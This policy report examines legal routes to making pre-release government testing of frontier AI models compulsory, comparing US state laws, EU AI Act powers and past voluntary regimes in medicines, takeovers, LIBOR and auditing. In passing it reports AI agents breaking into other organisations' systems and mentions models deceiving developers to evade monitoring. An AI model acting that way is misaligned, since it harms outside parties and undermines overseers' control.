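Still, a company that makes a specific written commitment has to follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged in September that OpenAI had then released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without assigning any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It had assessed the models under a different internal framework, which has no loss-of-control category, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The allegation is easy to check because it depends on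 whether OpenAI assigned the tiers. If the framework were purely voluntary, failing to follow it would raise no legal question.

SB 53's reporting duties have a large gap. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, lawmakers had narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

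After the attack, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had once opposed the law. OpenAI's proposal is fairly narrow, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It would have covered the July break-in, but perhaps not an agent that did damage only inside its own developer's network.

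If the 30-day promise is in the developer's framework, releasing the model on day five breaks the law in California, and will in New York from January. Each state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, but neither framework law expressly lets a court halt the release for breaking the framework. California's attorney general could seek an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, but a judge would have to accept that a company's own document can justify taking its product off the market.

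The developer can also rewrite the promise. Both laws require it to publish a material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. So it could arguably drop the commitment, release the model the next day, and explain the change nearly a month later. It would still have to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in the report that accompanies each new model. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a contract that gave CAISI first access to a model could make a promise to give AISI 30 days with it unenforceable under SB 53. Congress could also override both state laws.

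New York has a few tools that California lacks. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, which makes registration a condition of doing business, although the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's authority broad, but the office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced her own AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

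The amendments also weakened New York's law by cutting the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains. In May 2026 a state senator introduced *S10456* (New York State Senate, 2026), a bill that would have the office set minimum standards for frameworks. This would fix the approach's main weakness, which is that developers decide how much to promise.

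Illinois's governor signed a frontier AI law in July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law goes further than those of the other two states by requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). An auditor who compared the framework with the access logs would notice a test that ended 25 days early, though possibly not until months after the release.

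### Conditions on purchasing and public computing

Governments buy a lot of AI, and they can refuse to buy from a developer that skips testing. The testing duty comes from a clause in the purchase contract or from a purchasing rule that applies across government. The United States already does something similar for cloud computing through FedRAMP, under which cloud services generally need a security authorisation before federal agencies use them. A July 2025 executive order on political bias in AI also directed agencies to put conditions in their contracts for language models, and to make a supplier that breaks them pay for removing its system.

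An agency whose supplier breaks a condition can end the contract, withhold payment or, in serious cases, bar the company from future government work. The penalty can be larger in the United States, where a company that knowingly lies about meeting an important contract condition in order to get paid can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. Unlike the other routes described here, this one pays insiders to come forward, because private citizens can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. An employee who knew that the 30-day test had lasted five days would therefore have a financial reason to report it.

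That threat only works if the developer lies. A developer that openly releases a model after five days at worst loses the contract, and keeps selling to everyone else. Unless the clause covers all releases, the developer could also give the government a tested version and the public an untested one. Officials who already depend on a model may be reluctant to cancel the contract. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began over limits the company wanted on military use of its models, also shows that a government can use its buying power against a developer's restrictions.

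A state could also make testing a condition of using public computing, but this would give it even less leverage. SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but those provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. Frontier developers also rent or build more computing than any public research cluster provides, so the condition would mostly bind universities and small companies.

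### Emergency and national-security powers

The US Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the president act without an agreement. The government can demand information it needs to administer the act, and wilful refusal is a crime. It can also require a company to accept government orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders.

In October 2023, President Biden used the information power to order developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. That made reporting compulsory without a new law, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress also has to renew most of the act every few years, so a testing regime built on it could lapse if Congress does not renew it.

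The act is a poor fit for testing in any case. Test results are clearly information, but it is less clear that a working model is. If the government ordered access as a service, the developer could cite the rules on priority orders, which let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, since few developers sell unrestricted copies of unreleased models. Neither the power to demand information nor the power to place priority orders lets the government forbid a release, which is what the evaluator in the example needs on day four.

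Export controls can stop a developer from supplying a model abroad, as the Commerce Department showed with Mythos and Fable, but they do not require a developer to let anyone test a model or to hold back a launch at home. Courts have also limited presidents' use of emergency authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because no law authorised him to.

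Britain's nearest equivalent is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. They might be enough to block one model known to be dangerous. But a broken testing schedule would be very unlikely to qualify as an emergency, and until someone has tested the model, ministers may have no evidence that it threatens serious damage.

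### A statute that imposes testing directly

A legislature can also forbid any developer to release a covered model until 30 days after the evaluator gets access. The ban would apply regardless of what the developer says on its website, who its customers are or what contracts it has signed.

Since 1976, American law has required companies planning a large merger to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. Officials can end the wait early for a harmless deal, or extend it by asking for more information. Companies that go ahead too soon face a penalty for every day they are in breach, and the government can ask a court to order compliance. The waiting period starts only when the filing is complete. A similar rule would be useful for AI, because the period would not start if a developer supplied a restricted copy of its model or no technical support.

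Under such a law, the release on day five would itself be illegal. If the regulator heard about the launch beforehand, it could seek an injunction. After the launch, it could ask a court to order a hosted model taken offline until the test was finished. It could not retrieve an open model that people had already downloaded, so the penalty for releasing one early would have to be large enough to deter the release.

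Drafting is harder than the 30-day example suggests. In 2024 the British government was planning a bill to make developers' existing commitments binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) warned that not all of them would translate easily into law. For example, a law that used the Seoul text's wording and told companies to consider outside evaluation "as appropriate" would require very little of them. The institute recommended leaving technical details such as model access and thresholds mostly to delegated rules, which officials or expert bodies can update as the technology changes. But whoever writes those rules can also weaken them, usually with less public attention than an act of Parliament gets.

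In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders in September for mandatory independent audits and safety standards that the government sets and enforces. They argued that voluntary transparency goes "only as far as tech companies will allow". Their position that companies should not set their own rules also counts against relying on framework laws like SB 53.

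One reasonable objection to a fixed waiting period is that thirty days may be far too long for a small update and too short for a model with unfamiliar abilities. A delay can also hold back a useful model, such as one that finds security flaws before attackers do. Early clearance would help when the period is too long, and extensions when it is too short, but both give officials discretion that a developer may want to challenge.

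Developers could still avoid the law by keeping a model just below the legal threshold, using it internally for months, or, if the law defined release loosely, calling a wide launch a "research preview". They could also stay out of the country. If Britain had had such a law in September 2026, Anthropic would have had to choose between refusing the White House's request to keep new models from AISI and delaying the British launch of any model the law covered. The law might not have got AISI the model any sooner, but it would have kept an untested one off the British market.

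### Co-regulation and the EU's code of practice

The EU combines a statute with a voluntary code, an arrangement called co-regulation. The legislature sets the duties, and outside experts, companies and officials work out the practical detail together in the code.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to write a safety framework, follow it, and send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk.

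Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The duties in the AI Act apply to all six companies. A signatory can point to the code as evidence of compliance, while Meta has to show that it meets the same duties by other adequate means and can expect more questions from the Commission. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

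A developer's promise is harder to abandon in Europe than in California. A developer that deletes a commitment from its SB 53 framework may have no duty left on that point, while one that leaves the European code must still comply with the AI Act, and the Commission can demand access to its model.

The code generally calls for independent outside evaluation of systemic-risk models, but it makes exceptions, for example where a model is about as safe as one that has already passed. It does not guarantee a government evaluator 30 days. If the developer in the example had put that promise in its safety framework, breaking the promise would count against the developer as a signatory. But the Commission's main concern under the act would be whether the testing was adequate. Five days might be enough for a minor revision of a well-studied model, but probably not for a model with new abilities in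 cyber attack. If the testing was inadequate, the developer would be in breach of the act whether or not it had signed the code or promised anyone 30 days.

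## Voluntary regimes in medicine and finance that were later written into law

Legislatures have turned voluntary oversight into law before, in industries where the companies knew far more than the state did. Four well-documented cases are drug safety and company takeovers in Britain, the LIBOR interest-rate benchmark, and the auditing of public companies in the United States. Only two of these voluntary regimes failed before they were written into law.

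### Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs

Around 1960, doctors in Britain and many other countries prescribed a sedative called thalidomide to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. British law let companies sell most new drugs without showing anyone evidence that they were safe. A committee under Lord Cohen, a physician, recommended a voluntary system of checks, followed later by a statutory one. Ministers accepted the plan in April 1963 and told Parliament that the drug industry and the medical profession had promised to co-operate (Hansard, 1963).

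The Committee on Safety of Drugs started work at the beginning of 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh professor of therapeutics. It had no legal powers, but the industry's two main trade associations promised that their members would not test a new drug on patients, or sell it, against the committee's advice. Companies submitted chemical data and the results of animal and human tests, and the committee decided first whether clinical trials could begin and later whether the drug could go on sale. The Spectator's *Living with Drugs* describes the members as unpaid practising physicians, with a small full-time staff of doctors and pharmacists.

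At first even sympathetic observers were unsure that this would work. Lord Taylor told the Lords in March 1964 that he thought companies would increasingly submit their drugs, "at least, I hope so", and guessed that about 500 new preparations were coming forward each year (Hansard, 1964). By February 1965 the committee had rejected ten drugs. The health minister, Kenneth Robinson, said the committee had no evidence that any of them had reached the market, but he would not name them (Hansard, 1965). The committee kept its decisions confidential unless a company sold a drug without or against its advice, so companies that complied avoided bad publicity.

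The committee was also quick. In *Red taping drugs* (*The Spectator*, 1970), a former assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal* put the average time for a marketing decision at under three months. If the staff objected to something in a submission, they rang the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting. The writer was attacking the new law, so his praise should be discounted somewhat, but the ministers who replaced the committee praised it almost as highly. He also pointed out that companies knew the government would legislate if they defied it.

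The voluntary system never broke down. The committee reported in 1965 that it did not feel hampered by its lack of powers, but it wanted Parliament to make the arrangements permanent. Robinson told MPs in 1966 that legislation was necessary and would come "when Parliamentary time permits" (Hansard (1966)). Two years later Lord Kennet gave the Lords two reasons for the Medicines Bill. The first was that one or two "fringe firms" had made the government want a statute in reserve. He did not say what the firms had done, and Lord Newton, who had helped set up the scheme as a minister, said he had not heard of them. The second was that Britain was among the few technically advanced countries without statutory controls, which made it awkward to discuss drug safety with the others (Hansard (1968)).

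The Medicines Act 1968 made it illegal to market or import a new drug without a product licence, or to test it on patients without a certificate. *Orphans in the Market* notes that companies had to satisfy the authorities that a drug was effective as well as safe. The act also gave companies rights they had lacked under the voluntary scheme. The expert committee had to hear an applicant before it could advise a refusal, and the applicant then had 28 days to ask for a second hearing before a new Medicines Commission. In Hansard's *Medicines Bill*, Robinson told the Commons that the bill would have been worse if it had been written four years earlier, without the committee's experience.

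Much of the old system carried over. Part-time experts still assessed new drugs, officials still dealt informally with companies, and Dunlop became the first chairman of the Medicines Commission. But health ministers now held the licensing power, which gave the state control over companies, and the experts gained little protection from the state. A committee under Lord Sainsbury had recommended a strong commission that would control advertising and enforce its own decisions independently of the minister. The government refused because it thought a minister responsible to Parliament should make rules backed by criminal penalties. Sainsbury complained that the commission in the bill was "an advisory body with very little statutory independence".

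The act was also slow to reach drugs already on sale. Licensing began only in 1971, and existing products received "licences of right" without a fresh review. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes how Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that some researchers suspected of causing birth defects, stayed in use under these arrangements. In 1975, after a European directive, the government set up a committee to review old drugs, which finished its work in 1990. A law on AI testing would need a rule for models already on the market, or it would miss the ones most people use.

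Companies later complained about the cost. OHE (1982), a study by a research office that the drug industry had founded, examined claims that the act forced companies to hire more staff, lengthened development and pushed research abroad. *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987), an official review, concluded that the act had "stood the test of time well", but warned that delays longer than safety required kept useful drugs from patients and damaged the industry.

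### The Takeover Panel

A takeover bidder can cheat small shareholders, for example by quietly paying a few large investors more than it offers everyone else. In 1968, after a series of bitter bids, the Bank of England and the main institutions of the City of London, Britain's financial centre, set up the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers to apply a code of conduct. The code had no legal force, but banks, brokers and investors agreed to follow it. A company that defied the panel risked public censure, and other City firms might refuse to work for it.

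The panel could rule within days, while a bid was still open. Many of its staff were bankers, lawyers and accountants on loan from their firms, who knew the tactics from seeing colleagues use them. The panel could also change its rules without waiting for Parliament when bidders found a way around them.

The courts began to supervise the panel long before Parliament gave it any powers. In 1986 Datafin, a company bidding for a printing business, complained to the panel that a rival bidder had broken the code. The panel dismissed the complaint. When Datafin went to court, the panel argued that judges could not review its decisions because its authority came only from consent. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), holding that the panel was in practice part of the government's system for regulating the City and was backed by statutory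 powers and penalties. Datafin still lost because the judges found nothing wrong with the panel's decision. They also indicated that they would rarely interrupt a live bid and would usually give guidance for future cases instead.

Nearly twenty years later, the panel was given a basis in statute because of an EU directive on takeovers, which member states had to implement by May 2006. The directive required a supervisor with a legal basis, and the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) give compliance as the reason for the change. There had been no scandal, and the City had resisted the directive for years, fearing that companies would use lawsuits to delay hostile bids.

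The law gave the panel the power to demand information, to order parties to stop or remedy a breach, and in some cases to order them to compensate shareholders. The panel could ask a court to enforce any of these demands and orders. Private Funds CFO's *Powers of the panel* reports that some observers thought the panel was more powerful and busier than at any time in its 39 years, with 143 bids in 2006/07. Parliament also addressed the City's fear of lawsuits by providing that a breach of the code does not make a deal void.

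Very little else changed. The panel still writes its own rules, decides its own constitution and makes its own appointments, and the act secured its funding. *PCP 2005/5* (2005), a consultation paper the Takeover Panel issued before the change, predicted that it would have little practical effect on the panel's daily work. That seems to have been right, since the panel did not ask a court to enforce a ruling until 2017. David King, a businessman living in South Africa, had refused to bid for the remaining shares in the company that owned Rangers football club. The Scottish courts ordered him to make the offer, and he eventually did. Britain has since left the EU, but the panel's functions still rest on the 2006 act, with amendments.

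### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. The British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, ran it from 1986. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow, and the association's agent discarded the highest and lowest figures and averaged the rest. Lenders and traders around the world wrote the result into their contracts because using a shared benchmark was easier than negotiating a new one each time. By 2012, mortgages, company loans and derivatives worth around $300 trillion depended on it.

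The banks that submitted the figures also held contracts whose value depended on the average, and the association meant to check the banks also represented them. Traders at several banks asked colleagues to raise or lower submissions to benefit their positions. During the 2008 financial crisis, some banks also submitted rates that were too low, to avoid looking short of money. On 27 June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay £290 million to British and American regulators.

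Prosecutors then had to rely on general fraud and false-accounting laws because, as Out-Law explained at the time, no offence dealt specifically with LIBOR. This was still causing problems in 2025, when the Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known of the traders, because the trial judge had told the jury that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be genuine. The banks' own rules had never clearly settled that question, and the jury should have decided it.

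Soon after the Barclays penalty, ministers commissioned a review from Martin Wheatley, a senior official at the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator. He reported within about three months and acknowledged that he had worked quickly "of necessity" (Wheatley, 2012). His ten recommendations, listed in a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2012), included regulating both the submission and the administration of LIBOR, making manipulation a crime, and taking the benchmark away from the bankers' association. Parliament was already considering a Financial Services Bill, so the government amended it. The act passed that December and took effect in April 2013.

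One of the new powers let the regulator require banks to submit rates, as the UK Government had announced. Banks had taken part willingly while it carried little risk, but after the scandal a careless submission could bring a fine or prosecution, so many had good reason to leave. Similarly, if a law makes AI developers liable for what they show an evaluator but leaves access voluntary, cautious developers may stop showing anything.

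Wheatley kept the banks involved. According to IBTimes UK's *Libor Fixing Scandal*, he argued that it would be inappropriate for the authorities to take over a benchmark that existed mainly for market participants. A commercial company replaced the bankers' association in 2014, but the panel banks continued to submit estimates.

The reform did not save LIBOR. Banks had made far fewer of the loans it was supposed to measure since the financial crisis, so even honest submissions were largely guesses. In 2017 the regulator announced that after 2021 it would no longer persuade or compel banks to take part, and the last version of LIBOR ended in 2024. The law had made submissions more trustworthy but could not restore the lending they were meant to reflect. Similarly, an AI testing law could compel a developer to hand over a model without making the tests any better.

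### Company audit in the United States

Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, but the company pays the auditor. From 1977 American accountants tried to reassure the public through peer review, in which one accounting firm examined another's quality controls every three years. No law required these reviews, but the profession's own rules eventually made them compulsory for firms with publicly traded clients. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession but made up mostly of people from outside it, monitored the reviews.

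Peer review spread written procedures and regular checks to firms that might not otherwise have adopted them. It was much worse at finding fault with the largest firms, which reviewed each other and so had a reason to be lenient. None of them failed a review in about 25 years. The oversight board relied on the profession for funding, and in 2000, when it planned special reviews of whether auditors were independent of their clients, the profession's representatives refused to pay for them.

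Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts from investors, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. A few weeks later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest peer review, by Deloitte. In January 2002 the oversight board voted to dissolve itself in protest at a reform plan that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, had worked out without it. In June WorldCom, a telephone company and another Andersen client, admitted to an enormous accounting fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month, with three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate.

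The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. Audit firms must register with it before auditing US-listed companies. It inspects the biggest firms every year and the others at least every three years, writes auditing standards, and can fine or ban firms and individuals. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so audit firms can no longer withhold money from a review they dislike. To keep accountants from running the board, Congress allowed only two of its five members to come from the profession. The board began by adopting most of the profession's existing standards. Private firms still carry out the audits, and companies still choose and pay them.

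By 2026 the board was undergoing a large change of direction. The SEC appoints its members, and a 2010 Supreme Court ruling weakened their protection from dismissal. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the idea. The SEC's new chairman also pushed out the board's chair that year. The board had a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, when it asked for comments on its plan for 2026 to 2030 (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB wants input on its draft strategic plan*). The SEC hosted the swearing-in of another new member, Kyle Hauptman, in August (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*).

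The new leadership has loosened some rules. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board now proposes to drop its 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to judge their quality controls. The board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialist enforcement units, which Prickett (2026) describes in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* as a way to strengthen its investigations. The statute has kept the board in existence but leaves the SEC much influence over how strict the board is.

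### How the four conversions compare

| | Medicines | Takeovers | LIBOR | US audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary regime began | 1964 | 1968 | 1986 | 1977 |
| Who ran it | Experts appointed by ministers | City institutions | Banks' trade body | Accounting profession |
| What prompted the law | A plan from the outset | EU directive | Manipulation scandal | Enron and WorldCom |
| Law passed | 1968 | 2006 | 2012 | 2002 |
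| Who ran it afterwards | Ministers, advised by experts | The same panel | A new company, under a regulator | A new board, under the SEC |

Legislation did not require a scandal, but scandals made it much faster. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, and Parliament regulated LIBOR less than six months after the Barclays penalty. Both voluntary regimes had by then run for about a quarter of a century and had drawn criticism for years. The medicines case is harder to classify. The thalidomide scandal produced the voluntary committee, but the law came almost seven years after the drug's withdrawal, and licensing almost ten, although ministers of both parties had long agreed that they would legislate.

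Government testing of AI is still young by these standards. In late 2026 AISI was about three years into its work with developers. At the same point in the Dunlop Committee's work, a minister had promised legislation, and a detailed government plan followed some months later. AI's closest equivalent to Enron's collapse is probably the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It led to a lawsuit and calls for stronger laws, but neither Congress nor Parliament had passed a testing law by early December. That may be because the victims were companies and the damage was limited, whereas thousands of people lost their jobs and savings when Enron collapsed.

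Expertise survived best where the voluntary bodies had kept some distance from the companies they checked. Dunlop's committee had earned the trust of both industry and government, and Parliament built on it. The Takeover Panel depended on City firms for its staff but still ruled against them, and it changed little when it was put into law. The bankers' association and the accounting profession supervised their own members, and both lost that role. The bodies that replaced them still needed people who understood the work, and the audit board hired many of its inspectors from accounting firms.

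Keeping experts after the conversion is a separate problem, because no statute can require experienced people to stay. *PCAOB chief auditor to depart* (Hagy, 2026) reports that the audit board's chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, left in July 2026 after 17 years. One departure proves little, but this one came during an overhaul of the organisation.

On this evidence, AISI looks more like the Dunlop Committee than the bankers' association. The government appoints its experts, and developers co-operate partly because they want to avoid a law. A statute could therefore add powers to AISI without replacing it. Under the accord that American developers signed in September 2026, the companies choose who checks them. This is closer to the old peer-review system, which let the large accounting firms choose their reviewers and failed to catch Andersen.

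### Where the comparison with AI weakens

The drug industry had many companies, and the few that ignored the committee were minor firms. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. That makes a voluntary deal easier to arrange, but a single refusal leaves a large gap in coverage, as when Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice. Having so few companies can also make the law harder to enforce. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four big audit firms, and officials became wary of losing another. When prosecutors investigated KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled for $456 million, sparing the firm a trial it might not have survived. A government that relied on three or four AI developers for defence and public services would probably be just as cautious.

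AI also changes much faster than medicines do, since a developer may replace a model within months, while an approved drug keeps the same chemical composition. More than seven years passed between the Dunlop Committee's first reviews and the start of licensing. The same interval for AISI would end in 2031, when the law might describe systems that nobody uses any more. But most of that delay came from waiting for parliamentary time and preparing the licensing system, and the LIBOR case shows that Parliament can move faster when it wants to. The Medicines Act also left much of the detail to ministers' regulations. Lord Newton complained about this at the time, but it allowed later governments to update the rules without a new act.

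Parliament made drug testing compulsory in 1968, before the science was ready. Four years earlier, Lord Taylor had told the Lords that the problem of predicting harm to a human embryo was "virtually insoluble at the moment", because thalidomide appeared harmless in most of the animals that laboratories used. That danger had led to the committee's creation. Parliament could make testing compulsory anyway because the act required companies to submit their evidence and let experts judge how much it proved. This precedent weakens the common argument that AI testing should stay voluntary because the science isn't ready, although those experts had decades of pharmacology and clinical experience to draw on, and AI evaluators have much less.

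For Britain, the comparison is hardest to apply to foreign companies. The Medicines Act controlled imports, so a Swiss manufacturer needed a licence just as a British one did. Parliament could control imports of AI models in the same way, but this would not cover models that a developer uses only inside its own company abroad.

A developer's own government can also obstruct testing. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities prevented the American audit board from inspecting accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, even though American law required it to inspect the auditors of companies listed in New York. China allowed the inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI. Britain then faced a similar obstacle to the audit board's, but had no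 statute to cite. Even with one, Britain would have less leverage than Congress had, because AI developers need British customers less than Chinese companies need American investors.

### Voluntary regimes that never became law

All four of these cases ended in legislation, so they can't show how often voluntary regimes do. A fair sample would also include regimes that stayed voluntary and regimes that disappeared. For example, England's Public Health Responsibility Deal of 2011, under which food and drink companies made pledges on salt, calories and alcohol, faded away within about five years, and no statute took over its pledges. Voluntary oversight may often end without leading to law.

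Britain had a voluntary Pesticides Safety Precautions Scheme, under which manufacturers submitted safety data before selling a new product. In June 1968 the government told MPs that the Medicines Bill was not the place to control pesticides and that the scheme would continue until Parliament passed a separate pesticides law (Hansard 1968, on the bill's later stages). Parliament did so in 1985, after the scheme had run for almost thirty years. The reasons for regulating drugs by law, such as the risk from a few uncooperative firms, applied to pesticides too. Public alarm over thalidomide probably explains much of why medicines were regulated by law sooner.

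The Advertising Standards Authority, which the British advertising industry set up in 1962, has lasted longer still without a statute of its own. It rules on complaints about misleading or offensive advertisements and publishes the results. A small levy on advertising funds it, and a separate body collects the levy so that the people judging an advertisement do not know how much the advertiser has contributed. The authority cannot fine anyone, but most advertisers comply because newspapers, broadcasters and websites generally refuse to carry an advertisement it has banned. It can also refer persistent offenders to officials with legal powers.

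Those conditions only partly exist in AI. A developer can offer a model through its own website, so it doesn't depend on other companies the way an advertiser depends on a newspaper.

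## Statutory powers to obtain and examine a model

A developer can keep outsiders away from a model until launch day. To see the model earlier without relying on goodwill, an evaluator needs an access power, which is a legal right to demand a model, information about it, or both. A one-line duty to "provide access" would achieve little, because a developer could comply by waiting until two days before launch and then supplying a slow connection to a copy that refuses every dangerous request. The law therefore also has to specify which models it covers, when the duty begins, what the developer must hand over, who protects confidential information, and what happens if the developer refuses.

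### The EU's Articles 91 to 93

AISI and CAISI have no statutory power to require access to a model, but the EU AI Office does, under three articles of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* pages give the text as of 27 July 2026. The pages mark changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a later amending law, and none are marked in these articles.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the developer of any general-purpose model for the documentation the act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A company may answer through lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system. On its own, the power is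 a weak basis for enforcement because nearly all the information comes from the company under examination.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office can do this to check compliance when the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The developer must give access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, or by other technical means, including source code.

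Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a developer take steps to comply with the act's documentation rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. Oddly, the Commission can request a recall whenever that is "necessary and appropriate", but it can request risk reduction, a milder measure, only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

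The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before using any of these powers. If, during talks under Article 93, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty without new legislation, though a Commission that is short of staff or reluctant to confront a developer might accept a weak offer.

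Articles 91 to 93 do not require a developer to wait for a test before releasing a model. The closest provision is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedures for evaluations and fines. In urgent cases, it lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the act. The three articles do not mention such interim measures, so the first developer subject to one may well challenge it in court.

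### Enforcement since August 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation followed on 10 August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

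Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, discussed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In one of the first uses of its compulsory power, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked about voluntary testing, specifically how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations.

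In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic over a model that had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

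Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies. Four months in, there was no public sign that the AI Office had evaluated any model under Article 92.

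That is slower than the Commission's public tone suggested. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Some of the delay comes from the act itself, because the AI Office can begin a compliance evaluation only after information requests have proved insufficient. It can skip that step when it investigates systemic risk, and agents that break into other organisations' computers seem a good reason to do so.

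### Which developers and models to cover

A legislature can define the covered models by training compute, measured ability or the developer's revenue.

Compute is the easiest criterion to apply because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and officials can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. Besides its threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk, the EU has a lower one of 10^23. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains that the Commission treats a model above this lower threshold as general-purpose if it can generate language. But compute is only a proxy for danger, because a developer can give a small model abilities that its training compute would not predict by training it on a larger model's answers or letting it reason for longer on each task.

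A threshold based on a model's measured ability is closer to the law's purpose, but officials would have to test a model to find out whether they had the power to test it. A revenue threshold limits the duty to companies that can afford to comply, though it misses a well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything yet.

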